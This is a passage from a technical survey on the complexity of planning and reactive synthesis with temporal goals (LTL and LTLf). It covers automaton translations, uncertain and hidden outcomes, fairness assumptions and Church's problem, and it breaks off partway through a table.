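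Their experiments used a world with four rooms, two stretches of corridor, and a robot that opens doors and carries one object at a time. They ran the translated tasks on FF, a planner that guides its search by estimating the distance to the goal, and on an extension of FF that supports the second translation. They compared both with TLPLAN, which takes the temporal goal directly and abandons a branch once the goal becomes impossible, but otherwise searches without such estimates.

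FF solved 13 of the 16 goals with the first translation, and its extension solved all 16 with the second. TLPLAN solved ten and ran out of memory on the other six. On the hardest goal it solved, it took more than a hundred times as long as the second translation and the search together. Hand-written hints about the domain made TLPLAN much faster, but it still ran out of memory on the same six goals.

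On another fifteen goals, of the form "first this, later that, and so on", the extended FF was compared with a planner that uses a Büchi automaton to guide its search. With hand-written hints and depth-first search, that planner also solved every goal, but its plan for the last one had 300 steps, against 115 for the extended FF. With breadth-first search, it found plans at least as short as the extended FF's but ran out of memory on the last five goals.

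These results show more about the value of distance estimates than about how much computation temporal goals require. Neither rival planner used distance estimates, and Baier and McIlraith write that they expected to win for that reason. The goals were also fairly simple, since the largest automaton in the first set had 37 states. Even so, one of the goals FF failed on had an automaton with only five states. That goal required all the objects to be in one room, and the action effects became so large that FF ran out of memory before it began to search.

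### One automaton state per subformula

The exponential number of new facts can be avoided. *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals* (Torres and Baier, 2015) gives a translation whose size is polynomial in the size of the formula. It uses alternating automata, which can be in several states at once and accept only if all of those states lead to success. *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (Baier, Camacho and colleagues, 2016) describes the automaton for finite traces, which has one state for each subformula, plus one that means "the trace ends here". The claim in that title conflicts with the 2EXPTIME-completeness result for LTLf goals, but the automaton doesn't depend on that claim.

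The active states work like a to-do list. For the robot's errand, the list starts with three items: stay out of B until the robot has been in A, get to B, and keep out of C. Entering A removes the first item, and entering B removes the second. The third stays on the list while the robot keeps moving, but at any step the automaton may replace it with "the trace ends here", and it accepts if the trace does end there. For the twenty-room goal, an automaton of this kind has about sixty states, because it has a state for each item rather than for each possible list.

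Some items offer a choice. An "until" can be settled now or carried over to the next step, and an "or" can be settled on either side. Baier and McIlraith's translation keeps track of every possibility, whereas Torres and Baier's follows a single run and leaves the choices to the planner, which makes them through extra bookkeeping actions inserted between the real ones. The task description is far smaller, but the plans are longer and the planner can now choose the wrong branch and have to back up. (De Giacomo and colleagues avoid both the large automaton and the extra actions, for goals written in terms of the past.)

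Torres and Baier prove that their translation is sound and complete, meaning that the translated task has a plan exactly when the original has one. Together with Bylander's result, this gives another proof that planning for LTLf goals is in PSPACE, without using a product graph. In their experiments, the method seemed to outperform the best existing translations by a wide margin on some classes of formulas, but it also had weaknesses. A polynomial translation keeps the planner's task to a reasonable size, but the search can still take exponential time.

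## Reaching a state when outcomes are uncertain or hidden

Suppose the goal is again only "be in room B", but the robot's actions can each have several possible outcomes, or the robot may not see the whole state. Either change can make planning harder, and together they make it 2EXPTIME-complete.

### Several possible outcomes

When the robot pushes the door to B, either it gets in or the door jams and leaves it in the corridor. If the door jams, the robot can release the latch, which always lets it in. The robot should release the latch only if the push fails, so it needs a strategy. A guaranteed plan is a strategy that reaches the goal whichever outcomes occur.

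De Giacomo and Rubin treat the problem as a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment then picks one of its outcomes. The planner solves it by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that satisfies the goal.
2. Mark every other state in which some action leads only to marked states, and note that action.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

A guaranteed plan exists exactly when the planner eventually marks the starting state, and the noted actions are the strategy. In the example, the planner marks "in B", then "corridor, door jammed", then "corridor, door working". It can mark the last state because both outcomes of a push are already marked. The work grows linearly with the size of the game, and so exponentially with the number of variables.

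If the robot had no latch to release and could only push again, the planner would never mark the corridor, because a hostile environment could jam the door every time. A planner may instead assume that if the robot keeps trying an action in the same state, every possible outcome eventually happens. Pushing until the door opens is then a valid plan, just as rolling a die until it shows a six works with probability 1. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) shows that deciding whether such a looping plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, and the problem is also EXPTIME-complete when the environment is an opponent.

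*Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) proved the original result and also showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete if plans are limited to polynomially many steps. With that limit, a program can explore the game one branch at a time and store only the current branch. Without it, planning with uncertain outcomes provably takes exponential time on some inputs, because P and EXPTIME differ.

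### Alternating machines

When outcomes are predictable, a machine can guess a plan one action at a time and discard the earlier actions. When outcomes are uncertain, a plan is a tree in which every branch must succeed. This matches the alternating Turing machine, a model of computation with two kinds of control state. The machine accepts from an existential state if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance, and from a universal state only if all of them do.

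In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that alternating machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. An ordinary program can simulate such a machine in exponential time by listing its configurations and working backwards to mark the accepting ones, as in the game above.

The converse holds because an alternating machine can check an exponentially long computation piece by piece. The computation can be written as a table with one row per step and one column per tape cell, which is too large to store. The machine starts with the claim that a certain cell in the last row shows acceptance. It guesses the contents of the three neighbouring cells in the row above, checks that they would produce the claimed content, and uses a universal step to select one of the three to check next. At the top row, it compares the claim with the input. If a claim is false,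 at least one of the three claims above it must be false too, so some sequence of selections exposes the error. At any time, the machine stores only a few symbols and the position of one cell.

Rintanen turns alternating machines into planning tasks, much as Helmert and Röger do for ordinary machines. In an existential state, each step the machine could take becomes a separate operator, and the planner chooses among them. In a universal state, the steps become outcomes of a single operator, and the environment determines which one occurs. A plan guaranteed to reach the goal exists exactly when the machine accepts.

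### Acting without observation

Suppose the robot sees nothing while it acts. Its plan is a list of actions again, but the list has to work from every possible starting state and for every outcome. Researchers call this conformant planning.

Tabajara and Vardi (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, use a game that shows how such a plan can work. A target sits on one of several positions in a row. The player can't see it and guesses a position each turn, after which the target must move one place left or right. With four positions, the guesses 2, 3, 3, 2 always include a hit:

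| Guess | Possible positions before the guess | Left after a miss | After the target moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | none | |

The player never learns where the target is, but can work out in advance which positions remain possible. The planning literature calls such a set of possible states a belief state. Although an action may have several outcomes in each state, it turns a set of possible states into exactly one new set. Planning without observation is therefore like planning in a predictable world, with sets of states in place of single states.

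A set can include or exclude each of the 2^n states, so there are 2^(2^n) possible sets. Haslum and Jonsson's *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* shows that if a plan exists, there is one of at most 2^(2^n) steps, since a plan never needs to visit the same set twice. Their algorithm guesses one action at a time and stores only the current set and a step counter. The set takes 2^n bits, one per state, and the counter takes about as many, so the problem is in EXPSPACE. With 40 variables, a single set takes about 137 gigabytes.

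Haslum and Jonsson also proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-hard, by reducing a problem about regular expressions to it. Rintanen gives a more direct proof, which simulates a Turing machine with an exponentially long tape. The simulation is difficult because a task of polynomial size can't have a variable for each tape cell.

Rintanen's task tracks only one cell, the "watched" cell. About twenty variables hold its position, another twenty hold the position of the machine's head, and a few more hold the watched cell's content and the machine's control state. The watched cell's position is unknown at the start and never changes. Each operator represents a step in which the machine reads a particular symbol. The operator's precondition is that if the head is on the watched cell, the cell contains that symbol.

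Suppose a plan is wrong about the content of cell 5,000. If the starting state is the one where cell 5,000 is watched, the precondition fails and so does the plan. A valid plan must work from every possible starting state, so it has to be right about every cell. The set of possible states contains one for each cell, and together they record the whole tape.

All the operators in this proof are deterministic, so an unknown starting state is enough to make planning EXPSPACE-complete. However, their effects depend on the current state, because writing a symbol changes the watched cell only if the head is on it. Haslum and Jonsson show that planning without observation is only PSPACE-complete if every operator is deterministic and has the same effects wherever it applies. A sequence of such operators has the same effect on each fact from every starting state, either making it true, making it false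 or leaving it unchanged, so a planner can summarise the sequence briefly.

### Eight states and 255 sets

Most robots see only part of the state. Suppose three doors are each open or shut, which gives 2^3 = 8 states. The robot's knowledge is the set of states the doors could be in. There are 2^8 − 1 = 255 such sets, excluding the empty set because the doors must be in some state. If the robot knows nothing, all eight states are possible, and seeing that door 1 is open leaves four.

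Labelling each door "open", "shut" or "unknown" would give only 3^3 = 27 descriptions. The other 228 sets represent relationships between the doors. For example, the robot may know that doors 1 and 2 are in the same position without knowing which. Haslum and Jonsson show that the complexity of planning without observation drops to PSPACE if labels of this kind can always describe what the robot knows.

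The number of sets grows very quickly with the number of variables:

| Variables | States | Nonempty sets of possible states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 255 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,295 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

With partial observation, the robot and the environment play the earlier game on these sets. The robot picks an action, which leads to a new set of possible states. Its next observation splits that set into parts, one for each thing it might see, and the environment picks the part. The robot wins when every state in the current set satisfies the goal. Backward marking solves this game in time polynomial in the number of sets, which is doubly exponential in n. (Tracking the probability of each state would give infinitely many belief states, but a plan that must succeed with certainty needs only the sets.)

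Rintanen proves that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The proof simulates alternating machines with exponential memory, which solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. Uncertain outcomes simulate the machine's universal steps, and a hidden watched cell simulates its exponentially long tape. For plans with loops, Rintanen also makes the plan count its steps and checks the count by watching one hidden digit.

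The goal in this proof is only that the machine is in an accepting state, so both exponentials come from the world, not from the goal. A compact description with n Boolean variables represents 2^n states, and when part of the state is hidden, the planner has to reason about sets of possible states, of which there are 2^(2^n).

Rintanen's results for reaching a state, when several starting states are possible, are as follows (every entry is a completeness result):

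| What the agent sees | One outcome per action | Several outcomes per action |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2EXPTIME |

If there is only one starting state, all three entries in the middle column become PSPACE, because the agent can then work out the current state without seeing it.

Planning under partial observation is easier when each action has one outcome, because each possible starting state then follows a single path through the plan. Observations only divide these paths among the branches. At any step, the sets of possible states on all branches together contain no more states than the starting set, so an algorithm can store them all in exponential memory. If actions have several outcomes, one state can lead to many, and this limit no longer holds.

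De Giacomo and Vardi had already found the same EXPSPACE-completeness for planning with deterministic actions, an unknown starting state, and any goal a Büchi automaton can express. They attribute the increase from PSPACE to having several possible starting states, not to the richer goals or partial observation.

### Adding temporal goals

Planning to reach a state under partial observation already takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. De Giacomo and Vardi proved in *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis Under Partial Observability* (2016) that temporal goals do not add another exponential. The problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is with full observation, when a single LTLf formula describes both how the world behaves and what the agent must achieve. They describe the step from reaching a state to full LTLf goals as "for free" in terms of worst-case complexity.

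The obvious method translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, determinizes that automaton, and then builds sets of the deterministic automaton's states to account for the hidden facts. Each step can increase the size exponentially, so the method is triply exponential in the worst case. If the nondeterministic automaton has 8 states, the deterministic one can have 2^8 = 256, and there can be 2^256 sets of those, or about 10^77.

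De Giacomo and Vardi avoid the third exponential by starting from the negation of the goal. Suppose the robot must never be in room C while someone is using it, and can't see whether anyone is. Their method then works like this:

1. Negate the goal and build a nondeterministic automaton for the result. In the example, it accepts the traces on which the robot is in C at some step while someone is using it. This is the first exponential step.
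2. Delete the hidden facts from the automaton's transitions, so that the automaton guesses them. It now accepts whatever the robot could observe on a trace that violates the goal, which in the example means any visit to C. This step adds no states.
3. Determinize the automaton and swap its accepting and rejecting states. The result accepts only those observations for which the goal holds whatever the hidden facts are. This is the second exponential step.
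4. Solve the game on this automaton by backward marking, as if the robot could see everything.

Without the negation in step 1, deleting the hidden facts would leave an automaton that wrongly accepts a visit to C just because the room might be empty.

The method saves an exponential because it determinizes only once. A nondeterministic automaton already guesses how a trace might violate the goal, and after step 2 it also guesses the hidden facts. Determinizing it removes both kinds of guess together, whereas the obvious method removes them one after the other. (The method is for a single agent; with several agents that see different things, the problem can become undecidable.)

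Tabajara and Vardi implemented both methods and tested them on three families of games, including the one with the moving target. The method with three exponentials in the worst case was usually faster, despite its worse bound. In the moving-target game, the deterministic and nondeterministic automata had the same number of states, and in the other two families the nondeterministic ones were slightly larger, so the newer method had no exponential blowup to avoid. It also produced a less efficient encoding of the game. All three families were made by hand, and Tabajara and Vardi still expect the newer method to have an advantage when the deterministic automaton is doubly exponential.

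Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) show in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* that tracking sets of possible states doesn't have to add a third exponential. They represent each set by a single formula, the conjunction of everything the agent might still have to achieve. They then merge sets whose formulas are logically equivalent when each temporal part counts as a single variable. If the original formula has n subformulas, at most 2^(2^n) different sets remain.

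Their program also solves the game while it builds the sets, so it can stop before building them all. On Tabajara and Vardi's three families of games, it was between 28 and 127 times as fast as the better of two older tools, depending on the family. A version that built every set before solving the game was only slightly slower in two of the families, so most of the improvement there came from how the program builds the sets.

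## Finite temporal goals against an unpredictable environment

Planning with deterministic actions remains PSPACE-complete when goals are temporal. When actions have unpredictable outcomes, planning to reach a state is EXPTIME-complete, and planning for a temporal goal is 2EXPTIME-complete, even if the agent sees the whole state at every step and every run has to end. The extra exponential comes from determinizing the goal's automaton, which a planner can skip when actions are deterministic because it can choose the whole run in advance.

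De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015), proved this for synthesis, where the input is a single LTLf formula with no separate domain. At every step, the agent sets some of the facts in the formula and the environment sets the rest. For the office robot, the environment sets "a call comes in" and the agent sets "the robot answers". A winning strategy sets the agent's facts based on what the environment has done so far, and always reaches a point where the trace so far satisfies the formula.

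Planning is a special case of LTLf synthesis in which the agent's facts are its actions and the environment's facts describe the state. In *Finite LTL Synthesis as Planning* (2018), Camacho, Baier and colleagues write the formula as an implication that if the environment follows the rules of the domain, the agent performs only legal actions and reaches its goal. Conversely, De Giacomo and Rubin point out that any LTLf synthesis problem is a planning problem in a very simple domain that allows every action and every outcome.

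### From formula to strategy

Folding the domain into the formula makes it impossible to tell which of the two causes the difficulty. De Giacomo and Rubin therefore keep them apart until late in their algorithm:

1. Turn the domain into an automaton that reads actions and their outcomes.
2. Translate the goal formula into a nondeterministic automaton.
3. Determinize that automaton.
4. Form the product of the two deterministic automata.
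5. Solve a reachability game on the product by backward marking.
6. If the marking includes the start, return the strategy.

For a domain with n variables and a formula of length m, the objects can grow as follows, where c and d are constants:

| Object | Largest number of states |
|---|---|
| Domain automaton | about 2^n |
| Nondeterministic goal automaton | 2^(cm) |
| Deterministic goal automaton | 2^(2^(dm)) |
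| Product | about 2^n × 2^(2^(dm)) |

The domain automaton in step 1 is deterministic even though actions can have several outcomes, because it reads each action together with its outcome. When the robot pushes a door, nobody knows in advance whether the door will open or jam, but the automaton then reads either "push, door opens" or "push, door jams", and each leads to exactly one state.

Step 3 usually relies on the subset construction. Each state of the new automaton is a set of states of the old one, namely all those that some run on the trace so far could have reached. An automaton with k states has 2^k such sets, which accounts for the second exponential. (Some newer programs build the deterministic automaton directly. In *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025), for instance, each state is a formula, but the upper bound on the number of states is still doubly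 exponential.)

The marking in step 5 takes time proportional to the size of the product. The resulting strategy needs no memory on the product, because each pair already contains the goal automaton's state. In the real building, the robot has to track that state itself, so the goal automaton's states serve as the strategy's memory.

### The faulty gun

De Giacomo and Rubin use a variant of the Yale shooting problem, a standard example in research on reasoning about actions, to explain why step 3 is necessary. A turkey is alive and a gun seems to work. Shooting either kills the turkey or leaves it alive and reveals that the gun is faulty. In the second case, shooting again with care makes the gun work and kills the turkey. The agent can also wait, which changes nothing.

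The goal is F G ¬a, "eventually the turkey is never alive again". The agent can achieve it by shooting, and shooting again if the gun fails.

The nondeterministic automaton for this goal has the same form as the earlier one for F G b. When the turkey dies, the automaton may stay in its waiting state or move to its final state. The killing shot therefore leads to two pairs in the product, and the rules of the game must specify who chooses between them.

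If the environment chooses the automaton's transitions, it can keep the automaton in the waiting state forever. The game then never registers a win, even though the turkey is dead, and the planner wrongly reports that no strategy exists. If the agent chooses, it has to know at the moment of the shot whether the turkey will stay dead. It can safely assume so in this domain because nothing revives the turkey, but in general it would have to foresee the environment's moves, and a strategy may depend only on the past.

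The subset construction removes the choice by tracking the set of states the automaton could be in. While the turkey is alive, this set contains only the waiting state. Once the turkey is dead, the set contains both the waiting state and the final state, and it counts as accepting because it includes the final state. The deterministic automaton has only these two sets as its states, so determinization does not increase the size here.

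### Choosing a disjunct too early

In 2016, Baier and colleagues claimed in a note that LTLf synthesis is EXPTIME-complete. This contradicted De Giacomo and Vardi's 2015 theorem that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, since the two classes provably differ. Baier and colleagues withdrew the note two months later because of an error in the proof.

The proposed algorithm ran on an alternating machine and stored a list of subformulas still to be satisfied, like the alternating automaton that Torres and Baier use for predictable environments. It used universal steps to try every move of the environment and existential steps to guess the agent's replies. The list fits in polynomial memory, so a correct algorithm of this kind would have put the problem in EXPTIME.

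The algorithm also used existential steps for the choices inside the formula. On reaching "φ or ψ", it guessed one side, put that side on the list and discarded the other. Consider the goal

X r ∨ X ¬r

where r means that a call comes in. The goal says that at the next step there will be a call or there won't be, so the robot achieves it merely by continuing for one more step. The algorithm, however, has to choose a side before the environment moves. If it puts "call" on the list, the environment sends no call. If it puts "no call" on the list, the environment sends one. Both guesses fail, and the algorithm reports that the goal is unachievable.

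The written proof fails at the same point. It starts from the fact that, for a winnable goal, every sequence of environment moves leads to a trace that the automaton accepts. It then arranges the accepting runs into a single tree that branches whenever the environment moves. But the runs for "call" and "no call" differ in their first step, before the environment's moves have differed, so they can't share a branch. The other direction of the proof is correct, so a winning strategy does exist whenever the algorithm accepts.

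Choosing a side early is safe when outcomes are predictable, but the same researchers had also applied the method to uncertain outcomes. In their 2016 workshop paper, *Non-Deterministic Planning with Temporally Extended Goals*, Camacho, Triantafillou and colleagues stated that a translation through alternating automata was sound, complete and linear in the size of the formula. In the 2017 conference version, Camacho and colleagues describe the translation as sound but incomplete, and write that a complete version would no longer be linear.

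The two papers also contain a translation that avoids the problem. It gives each state of the nondeterministic automaton its own fact, as Baier and McIlraith do, and follows all the runs at once, which amounts to determinizing the automaton inside the planning task. The task then has exponentially many facts and so doubly exponentially many states. By 2018 all four contributors to the withdrawn note were citing LTLf synthesis as 2EXPTIME-complete. Their 2018 program starts with a nondeterministic automaton and determinizes it lazily.

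Some nondeterministic automata, called good-for-games automata, can be used in games without being made deterministic, because their guesses never require knowledge of the future. For certain goals, they are exponentially smaller than deterministic automata. But according to *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017), some LTL formulas still require good-for-games automata of doubly exponential size.

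### Remembering which blocks have appeared

A language that De Giacomo and Rubin take from the literature shows where the second exponential comes from. Suppose the robot hears a series of room codes, each a block of n bits, and then one more block, the query. The goal formula is true if the query matches one of the earlier blocks. With n = 2 and the series 01, 11, 01, the formula is true for the query 11 and false for 00.

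Let # mark the start of each ordinary block and $ the start of the query, and let 0 and 1 stand for "the current symbol is 0" and "the current symbol is 1". Writing X^i for i copies of X in a row, the main part of the formula is

F (# ∧ M₁ ∧ M₂ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ)

where Mᵢ is

(X^i 0 ∧ G ($ → X^i 0)) ∨ (X^i 1 ∧ G ($ → X^i 1))

The main part of the formula requires some block to match the query in all n bits. Another part ensures that there is exactly one query and that it comes last. The formula doesn't list any blocks, so its length grows with the square of n. The main part contains 60 X operators for n = 5 and 220 for n = 10.

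A nondeterministic automaton can guess, at the start of a block, that this block will match the query. It stores the block's n bits, ignores everything until the query, then compares the two. Since it stores only one block, a small multiple of 2^n states is enough.

A deterministic automaton has to record the set of blocks that have appeared, because any block could come as the query. There are 2^n possible blocks and therefore 2^(2^n) sets, and each set needs its own state. Suppose two different sets led to the same state. Some block would belong to only one of them. If that block came as the query, the automaton would give the same answer in both cases, and one of the answers would be wrong.

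The automaton therefore has at least 16 states for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. No construction can avoid this, because the argument applies to every deterministic automaton for the goal.

### Strategies with doubly exponential memory

De Giacomo and Rubin turn this language into a planning problem in which every successful strategy is very large. The domain has three actions: "step", "accept" and "reject". Each step makes the environment produce one more symbol, until it signals that it has stopped. The agent must then accept if the query matched an earlier block and reject if it didn't.

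A strategy that always answers correctly is itself a deterministic automaton for the language, so it needs at least 2^(2^n) memory states. The domain is the same for every n, with the same three actions and a handful of facts, and only the goal formula gets longer. (The proof assumes that the environment eventually stops, but De Giacomo and Rubin note that it can be adapted to an environment without this obligation.)

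The bound is on the number of memory states, not the number of bits needed to store them. For n = 5, a controller written out as a table has about 4.3 billion memory states, but a short program can play the same strategy with 32 bits of memory, one for each possible block. For n = 20, the program would need 1,048,576 bits, or 131 kilobytes. The result therefore rules out small tables but not short programs that use exponentially many bits of memory. A planner that outputs its strategy as a table takes doubly exponential time just to write it down.

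It also does not show that deciding whether a strategy exists is hard. A strategy clearly exists in the block game, just as a binary counter clearly reaches all ones, although the plan for doing so is exponentially long.

### Simulating an exponentially long tape

The proof that the decision problem itself is hard again uses alternating machines with exponential memory. De Giacomo and Vardi state that LTLf synthesis can simulate these machines. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) gives a full construction.

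The agent has to write out a computation of the machine, one configuration after another. A configuration lists the contents of all 2^n tape cells, and the agent writes each cell's n-bit number before its content. The agent chooses the machine's existential steps, and the environment chooses the universal steps. After each configuration, the environment also picks one cell to be checked.

The goal formula must check that the agent has simulated the machine correctly, without becoming exponentially long. It checks that each cell's number is one more than the previous cell's, which takes only a rule for adding 1 in binary. It checks the content of only one cell, which the environment selects. It finds this cell in the new configuration, finds the same cell and its two neighbours in the previous configuration, and tests whether the machine's rules produce the new content from the contents of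 those three cells.

The environment names the cell only after the agent has finished writing the configuration, so the agent has to get every cell right. If any cell is wrong, the environment can name it and win. The agent can therefore guarantee success exactly when the machine accepts. Rintanen's proof for partial observation uses a hidden watched cell for the same purpose. Here the agent sees everything but doesn't know the environment's next move.

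The domain is fixed in this construction too. The machine and its input appear only in the formula, so a longer goal is enough to encode any problem in 2EXPTIME.

### Adding a door and adding a bit

De Giacomo and Rubin proved that planning for LTLf goals is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain and 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal.

Adding a door to the robot's building adds one true-or-false variable and doubles the number of states in the product, but adding a bit to the room codes squares the minimum number of states in the deterministic automaton, from 2^(2^n) to 2^(2^(n+1)). Going from five bits to six raises that minimum from about 4.3 billion to about 1.8 × 10^19.

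For a goal of the form "eventually g", where g describes a state, the difficulty grows only polynomially with the size of the goal. The automaton has two states, "g has not been true yet" and "g has been true", however complicated g is. It is already deterministic, so the planner can skip step 3 and only has to evaluate g in each state of the domain.

Many temporal goals lie between these extremes. If determinizing a goal's automaton doesn't make it exponentially larger, planning takes only exponential time in the size of the goal. De Giacomo and Rubin cite business process modelling, where typical specifications combine patterns that have very small deterministic automata. The errand "visit A before B, and never enter C" also has a small deterministic automaton, with three states. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes the doubly exponential blowup as rare in practice.

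### Two kinds of fairness

So far the environment has been an opponent. Planners often assume a fair environment instead, in which a robot that keeps pushing a jammed door will eventually open it. Aminof and colleagues found that researchers had been using two definitions of fairness as if they were the same.

Under stochastic fairness, each possible outcome of an action has a nonzero probability every time the agent takes the action, and the plan must succeed with probability 1. State-action fairness assumes only that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action occurs infinitely often. It does not use probabilities.

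The two definitions lead to the same plans for reachability goals, but not for temporal ones. Suppose a robot with bad steering has one action, "move". From room A or room B, this action always takes it to the corridor, and from the corridor it can take it to either room. The robot's goal is to be in A and, two steps later, in A again.

If the outcome of each move from the corridor is random, the robot will eventually enter A twice in a row, so it achieves the goal with probability 1. But state-action fairness also allows a run that alternates forever: A, corridor, B, corridor, A, corridor, B, and so on. Both outcomes of moving from the corridor occur infinitely often in this run, yet the robot never returns to A after two steps. Since the robot has only one action available, no plan achieves the goal under state-action fairness.

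A run can also lose state-action fairness when a planner forms the product with the goal automaton. The automaton has to distinguish a robot that has just come from A from one that has just come from B, so the product pairs the corridor with at least two automaton states. In the alternating run, the robot always goes to B from one of these pairs and to A from the other. The run is fair in the building but unfair in the product, so an algorithm that assumes fairness in the product ignores it and accepts a plan that fails.

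Aminof and colleagues identify this mistake in three published algorithms, including De Giacomo and Rubin's 2018 algorithm for fair environments. All three appear correct under stochastic fairness, which does carry over to the product. The mistake does not affect the algorithm or the complexity results for an environment that acts as an opponent.

They also correct the 2018 proof that planning in fair environments is 2EXPTIME-hard in the size of the goal. That proof assumed that a successful strategy never visits the same state twice. This is true of memoryless strategies, but a strategy with memory may need to revisit a state, as when a robot on its way from A to B has to pass through the corridor a second time. The construction with the exponentially long tape replaces that proof and works for adversarial environments and for both kinds of fairness. It works under fairness because, when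 the machine rejects, the environment can make the agent's success impossible within finitely many steps, and any finite run can be extended to a fair one.

The complexity in the size of the goal is thus 2EXPTIME-complete in all three cases. For state-action fairness, Aminof and colleagues give an algorithm that takes exponential time in the size of the domain on a machine that can guess (NEXPTIME). The best lower bound they know is EXPTIME-hardness, and they leave open whether the guessing is necessary.

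## Endless temporal goals and the synthesis of reactive systems

Some systems have no final step at which their goal is achieved. A robot that has to answer every call, or a circuit that controls access to a computer's memory, must satisfy its specification for as long as it runs. Synthesis of such a system from an LTL formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is synthesis from an LTLf formula. Infinite runs therefore don't raise the worst-case complexity, but they make the algorithms considerably more complicated.

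### Church's problem

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked how to construct a circuit from a logical condition on its inputs and outputs over time. The circuit must satisfy the condition for every infinite sequence of inputs and compute each output using only the inputs it has received so far.

Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that lets two clients share a resource such as a communication bus. Each client sends requests and waits for a grant. The arbiter must never give both clients a grant at the same time, and every request must eventually lead to a grant. Finkbeiner shows a five-state machine that responds to the requests, and a much simpler solution that ignores them and gives each client a grant in turn.

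Researchers first stated such conditions in a form of monadic second-order logic called S1S. Its formulas can refer to moments in time and to sets of moments. "Every request from client 1 leads to a grant" becomes

∀x (R₁(x) → ∃y (y ≥ x ∧ G₁(y)))

where R₁(x) means that client 1 sends a request at time x, and G₁(y) that it receives a grant at time y. Sets of moments make it possible to express goals that LTL can't. For example, "be in B at every even-numbered step" becomes "there is a set that contains step 0 and every second step after it, and the robot is in B at every step in the set".

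J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem for S1S in 1969. They treated it as a game between the system and its environment, translated the formula into a deterministic automaton, and solved the game on the automaton's states. They also proved that if the system has a winning strategy, it has one with finite memory, which a circuit can carry out.

The translation takes the most computation. It builds an automaton for each part of the formula and combines them. An "or" merges two automata. A "there is" introduces nondeterminism, because the automaton must guess the object that is said to exist. A "not" can make the automaton exponentially larger, as it can for star-free expressions. Because "for all" means "there is no exception", a formula that alternates between "for all" and "there is" needs a new negation at every switch. If each negation turned k states into 2^k,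 three in a row would turn 4 states into 16, then 65,536, then a number with 19,729 digits.

No tower of exponentials of fixed height is an upper bound for all formulas. Larry Stockmeyer, who discussed this translation in his 1974 thesis, wrote that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed".

### Trading goals for speed

After Pnueli's 1977 paper on LTL, researchers returned to Church's problem with LTL as the goal language. Every LTL formula has an equivalent in S1S, so Büchi and Landweber's algorithm already covered all LTL goals. In *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, Vardi says that what remained for Pnueli and Rosner to contribute was "better algorithms!" By restricting goals to LTL, which cannot express some S1S goals such as "be in B at every even-numbered step", they reduced the running time from a tower of exponentials of unbounded height to a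 doubly exponential one.

But S1S requires so much computation mainly because its formulas can be so short, not because it can express goals that LTL can't. If formulas may refer to moments but not to sets of moments, the logic describes exactly the same sets of traces as LTL, yet deciding satisfiability still takes time that grows as a tower of exponentials of unlimited height. The same is true of star-free expressions on finite traces. Conversely, LDLf can express the goal about even-numbered steps, and synthesis for it is still in 2EXPTIME. Users who switched from S1S to LTL mostly gave up brevity, because the LTL version of a short formula about moments can be enormously longer.

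### Realizability as a game

In the early 1980s, several researchers tried to extract a program from an LTL formula by finding a trace that satisfies it. Vardi illustrates the flaw in this approach with a printer that must never print two jobs at once and must eventually print every job it receives. A trace on which nobody ever submits a job satisfies this specification, but a printer built from that trace would have no defined response to a job.

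The system needs a response to every sequence of inputs. Filiot, Jin and Raskin's *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis* defines this requirement, called realizability, as a game. The game is like the one for LTLf, except that it never ends. The system moves first in each round and wins if the infinite trace satisfies the formula. The formula is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins against every environment.

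In some versions of the game, the environment moves first in each round. A robot can achieve a goal such as G (s ↔ r), "answer at exactly the steps when a call comes", only if it sees the call before it moves.

In LTL, the arbiter's specification takes two lines:

G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)

G (r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G (r₂ → F g₂)

It is realizable, since giving grants in turn satisfies both lines. By contrast, an example from Piterman (2022), in *Reactive Synthesis*, is unrealizable because it requires knowledge of the future. For the office robot it reads

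s ↔ F r

where s now means that the robot switches on a light. The light must be on at the first step exactly if somebody is ever going to call. There is a correct choice for every sequence of calls, so a robot that knew the whole sequence could always satisfy the formula. But a strategy can depend only on the past. The environment makes no call at the first step and looks at the light. If the light is on, it never calls, and if the light is off, it calls at the second step.

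A formula can also be unrealizable because satisfying it depends on the environment. Filiot and colleagues give the example p U q, where the system controls p and the environment controls q. The environment wins by never making q true. Adding the assumption that q eventually becomes true changes the specification to F q → (p U q), and the system then wins by keeping p true forever.

### From the formula to the game

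The algorithm in Pnueli and Rosner (1989), *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, has three stages:

1. Translate the LTL formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton.
2. Determinize the automaton.
3. Solve a game in which the two players produce a trace and the deterministic automaton reads it.

The objects can grow as follows for a formula of length m, where O(m) means at most a constant multiple of m:

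| Object | Largest size |
|---|---|
| Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | n = 2^(O(m)) states |
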